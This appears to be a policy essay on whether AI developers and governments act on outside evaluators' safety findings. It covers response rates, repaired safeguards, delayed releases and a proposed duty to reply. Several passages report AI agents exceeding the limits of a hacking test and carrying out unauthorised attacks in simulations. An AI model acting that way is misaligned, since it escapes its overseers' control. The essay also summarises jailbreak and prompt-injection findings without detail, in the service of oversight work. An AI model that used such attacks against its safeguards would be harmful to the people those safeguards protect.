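Suppose an evaluator publishes a way to make a model explain how to produce a toxin. A statement that the model's developer takes safety seriously would not count as acting on the finding, because it isn't specific. A new filter would count only if the developer credited the evaluator's report. Blocking one phrase from the report would be specific but probably not proportionate, though reasonable coders could disagree about such cases.

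Governments did little better. The team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

The Belfer Center team also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if evaluation had similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

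*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices that use AI has all three. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, expert committees discuss the evidence in public, and the FDA can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell the device. AI evaluators can usually see some of what developers do, but they have very little power to make developers justify themselves or to impose consequences.

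The comparison is slightly unfair, because an evaluator such as METR is more like a university laboratory that tests drugs than like the FDA. Laboratories aren't expected to order recalls, but the FDA can act on what they find. Most governments have no equivalent agency for AI.

### What the count can't show

Companies publicly credited a finding in 25 of the 179 cases. They may have quietly fixed some or all of the other 154 problems, so the true response rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

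Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet. Describing a repaired safeguard may help the next attacker, and publicly admitting a problem may help someone who wants to sue. The newest findings were also only about three months old when the study came out.

Sometimes a company may be right not to act. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. A developer that doubts a finding could publicly explain why, but that presumably wouldn't count as a response under the study's rules because an explanation isn't a mitigation.

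The sample may also miss the findings that developers are most likely to act on, because it starts from published reports. Evaluators often report a weakness privately so that the developer can fix it first.

Errors can also run in the opposite direction, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards that works on many different requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A coder could reasonably record this as a response, although AISI had no way to tell whether the fix worked.

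The 86% is therefore best read as the share of serious findings for which the public can't tell whether the company did anything. That is still a bad result, because a pooling body that can't find out what happened to its advice can't learn which kinds are useful, and a government can't tell whether it needs to step in. Casper has also helped write the International AI Safety Report, an advisory publication, and the team's recommendations would give evaluators more influence. Both facts are reasons to look closely at what counted as "proportionate", though they don't make the figures less useful.

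### What developers changed after government tests

Developers' own accounts contain the best documentation of repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

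AISI's work on biological misuse took longer and probably changed more. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of the safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened between attacks, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules or to further train the software that detects misuse. By the end, AISI could still find attacks that worked everywhere, but developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

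These accounts flatter everyone involved. OpenAI presents the work as evidence that voluntary cooperation succeeds, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites similar improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic as a CAISI achievement. Still, they give specific details, and AISI agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI probably would not have made all the same repairs without the tests.

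Developers also respond in ways that are harder to classify. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. OpenAI publicly promised clearer procedures for reporting such incidents and said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss how to run dangerous tests safely. These steps are sensible, but promises about future tests would probably not count as mitigations in the Belfer Center study.

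### Why releases were delayed

A delayed release would be stronger evidence of influence than a repaired safeguard, because delay costs a company money. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced delays in autumn 2026, but neither credited an outside tester.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, AISI published its finding that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two problems sound similar, and OpenAI may have seen AISI's results in advance. But the timing could also be a coincidence, so it is unclear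 whether OpenAI was acting on those results.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. Dario Amodei said the software Anthropic uses to detect misuse was not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model. METR, SecureBio and Accenture already had evaluators inside the company, so they might have influenced the decision, but Amodei described the problem as one Anthropic had found.

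Governments have also intervened directly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* attributes both interventions to national security concerns and links neither to a particular test result. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI had shown officials what its models could do, so test results may have mattered, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

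These cases suggest that outside tests change a model's safeguards more often than its release date. This makes sense, because a developer can fix a specific weakness that an evaluator reports, whereas the decision to delay a release depends on many other things, including what rivals are about to release.

### How the British and American governments use their testers

According to the UK government's factsheet on the Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI's findings inform policy decisions and feed into its daily contact with AI companies and national security agencies. The factsheet doesn't give an example of a decision that a finding changed.

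The clearest public example concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. AISI gave it ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack three times. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the government then published an open letter to businesses. AISI's test probably contributed, since it gave ministers evidence that didn't come from Anthropic. But Anthropic's warnings had already attracted much attention, and the government might have written the letter anyway.

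In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The statement shows that ministers value AISI's access, but it doesn't show what they did about the risks.

AISI's findings may also influence legislation. After AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

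Parliament has had more trouble getting AISI's advice. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to AISI's director that AISI had not confirmed a meeting for almost two months after the committee requested one. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The committee needed AISI's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the future of work. Legislators could easily have the same trouble with a pooling body that reported only to ministers.

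Governments can also stop their own testers from publishing results. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models for other agencies. In July it released with AISI a joint assessment of a Chinese model, so the halt was either temporary or incomplete. Officials may well have used CAISI's unpublished work, but nobody outside the government could check whether they used it well.

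### Advice based on published research

Another way to advise governments is to summarise other people's evidence, as the International AI Safety Report does. The report grew out of an advisory panel that Rishi Sunak announced in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, with shorter updates later that year.

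Experts from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) advise Bengio on the content. They give only technical feedback. The report endorses no particular policy, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. It also makes no recommendations that a government could be accused of ignoring.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) depends on developers wherever they are the main source of evidence. For example, it compares how often attackers could hijack models from several companies by hiding instructions in material the models read. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling. Developers reported these figures, and the report's chart draws on research cited in a document from Anthropic, one of the companies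 compared. Bengio and colleagues label the figures clearly, but they can't include results that developers left out.

The report also describes how three leading developers strengthened their safeguards because their internal tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. The companies supplied both the evidence of the danger and the account of their response. AISI provides part of the report's secretariat, but this doesn't give readers access to AISI's confidential results. If a pooling body existed, the report could use its comparisons and depend less on what each developer chose to publish.

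It is difficult to trace what policymakers have done with the report. The most visible connection is that Bengio and Marietje Schaake, one of the report's senior advisers, both chaired groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They presumably drew on what they had learned from the report, but they were experts before it existed, so the code might have looked much the same without it.

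In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a newer panel with a similar role, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report for governments to discuss at a global meeting. The resolution that created the panel calls for the report to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and gives the panel no power to demand data from developers.

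The UN panel can reach many countries that have no AI institute of their own. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel will have to rely on what companies and a few national institutes publish about unreleased models. It is too new for anyone to judge its effect on policy.

### Should a pooling body only give advice?

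Supporters of a purely advisory body expect developers to share more with it, because a company might hand over much less if it thought the tester could use the results to block a product. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the software that monitors for misuse, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI made a similar argument in 2024, when it described independent evaluators as constructive partners to developers.

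Advice can also be quicker than regulation. CAISI and OpenAI could discuss a security flaw and fix it the next day, whereas a regulator might have to give formal notice and allow an appeal. And a voluntary body can start work before legislators agree on a law.

However, the FDA's files on drug trials show that compulsion can produce good evidence too. Whether compulsion reduces candour probably depends on what the body wants to know. Compulsion works well for records that a law can describe in advance, such as every test of a certain kind, but candour matters more for problems outsiders don't yet know to ask about, such as an odd result a researcher noticed last week.

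The main argument against advisory status is that developers can refuse to cooperate without consequence. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models, reportedly at the White House's request. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Cooperation continued later that autumn, when AISI tested Anthropic's 5.2 models before their release, but AISI had no right to require it.

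A developer can also give evaluators access and then disregard their results. Transformer says this happened with GPT-5.5 and argues that developers should not have the final say on releases. The example supports a narrower change. AISI's immediate problem was that it couldn't test the fix, and a right to re-test would have solved that without giving AISI a veto.

A body without powers has to rely on persuasion, and test results may not be very persuasive. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, reports that warnings from leading experts have been more useful in the group's campaigning than technical results without context. This is useful evidence because it comes from somebody who tries to influence politicians, though the writer opposes evaluation regimes altogether. A pooling body could supply some of the missing context by telling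 officials whether a result is unusual, whether it is getting worse, and which developers have already solved the problem.

### A duty to respond in public

Legislators could keep the body advisory but require a response to its recommendations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can't order the Department of Transportation to act on a recommendation, but the transportation secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, and the public can read the reply. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses.

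This would fix the main weakness in the Belfer Center data, because researchers would no longer have to guess whether a developer that said nothing had quietly repaired the problem, disagreed with the finding or neglected it. In Rost's terms, it would make developers justify themselves without giving the body power to punish them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that such a reply could list the recommendations the developer will adopt, who is responsible for each, and when the developer expects to finish, with regular progress reports to follow. Under a plan by Kalkar and colleagues, the company would also report its actions and its reasons for them to the evaluator and the licensing body. The evaluator would then re-test the system, including for new problems the repair might have caused, which would have covered the gap in the GPT-5.5 case.

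A duty to reply looks manageable if it applies only to significant findings. The Belfer sample contains 179 of these over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. Requiring a reply to all 1,120 findings would mean about 27 replies a month, and many would probably be form letters.

Some replies would have to stay confidential for a while, because they might reveal a weakness the developer hasn't fixed yet. The body could publish the date of the reply and a one-line status, then release the rest after the fix. It should also accept a reasoned disagreement as a full answer. Otherwise, developers might make pointless changes to satisfy the rule.

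A voluntary body could put the duty in its membership agreement. OpenAI has already accepted a narrow version for its embedded evaluators. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research announced in November 2026. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions.

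A law would work better than a contract, which wouldn't bind developers that never joined. It could penalize only a failure to answer, leaving developers free to reject the advice. It could also require ministers to reply when the body addresses a recommendation to the government. The Belfer study focused mostly on developers, but governments had taken documented action on fewer than one in five of the adverse findings. Governments also have less reason than companies to keep their answers secret.
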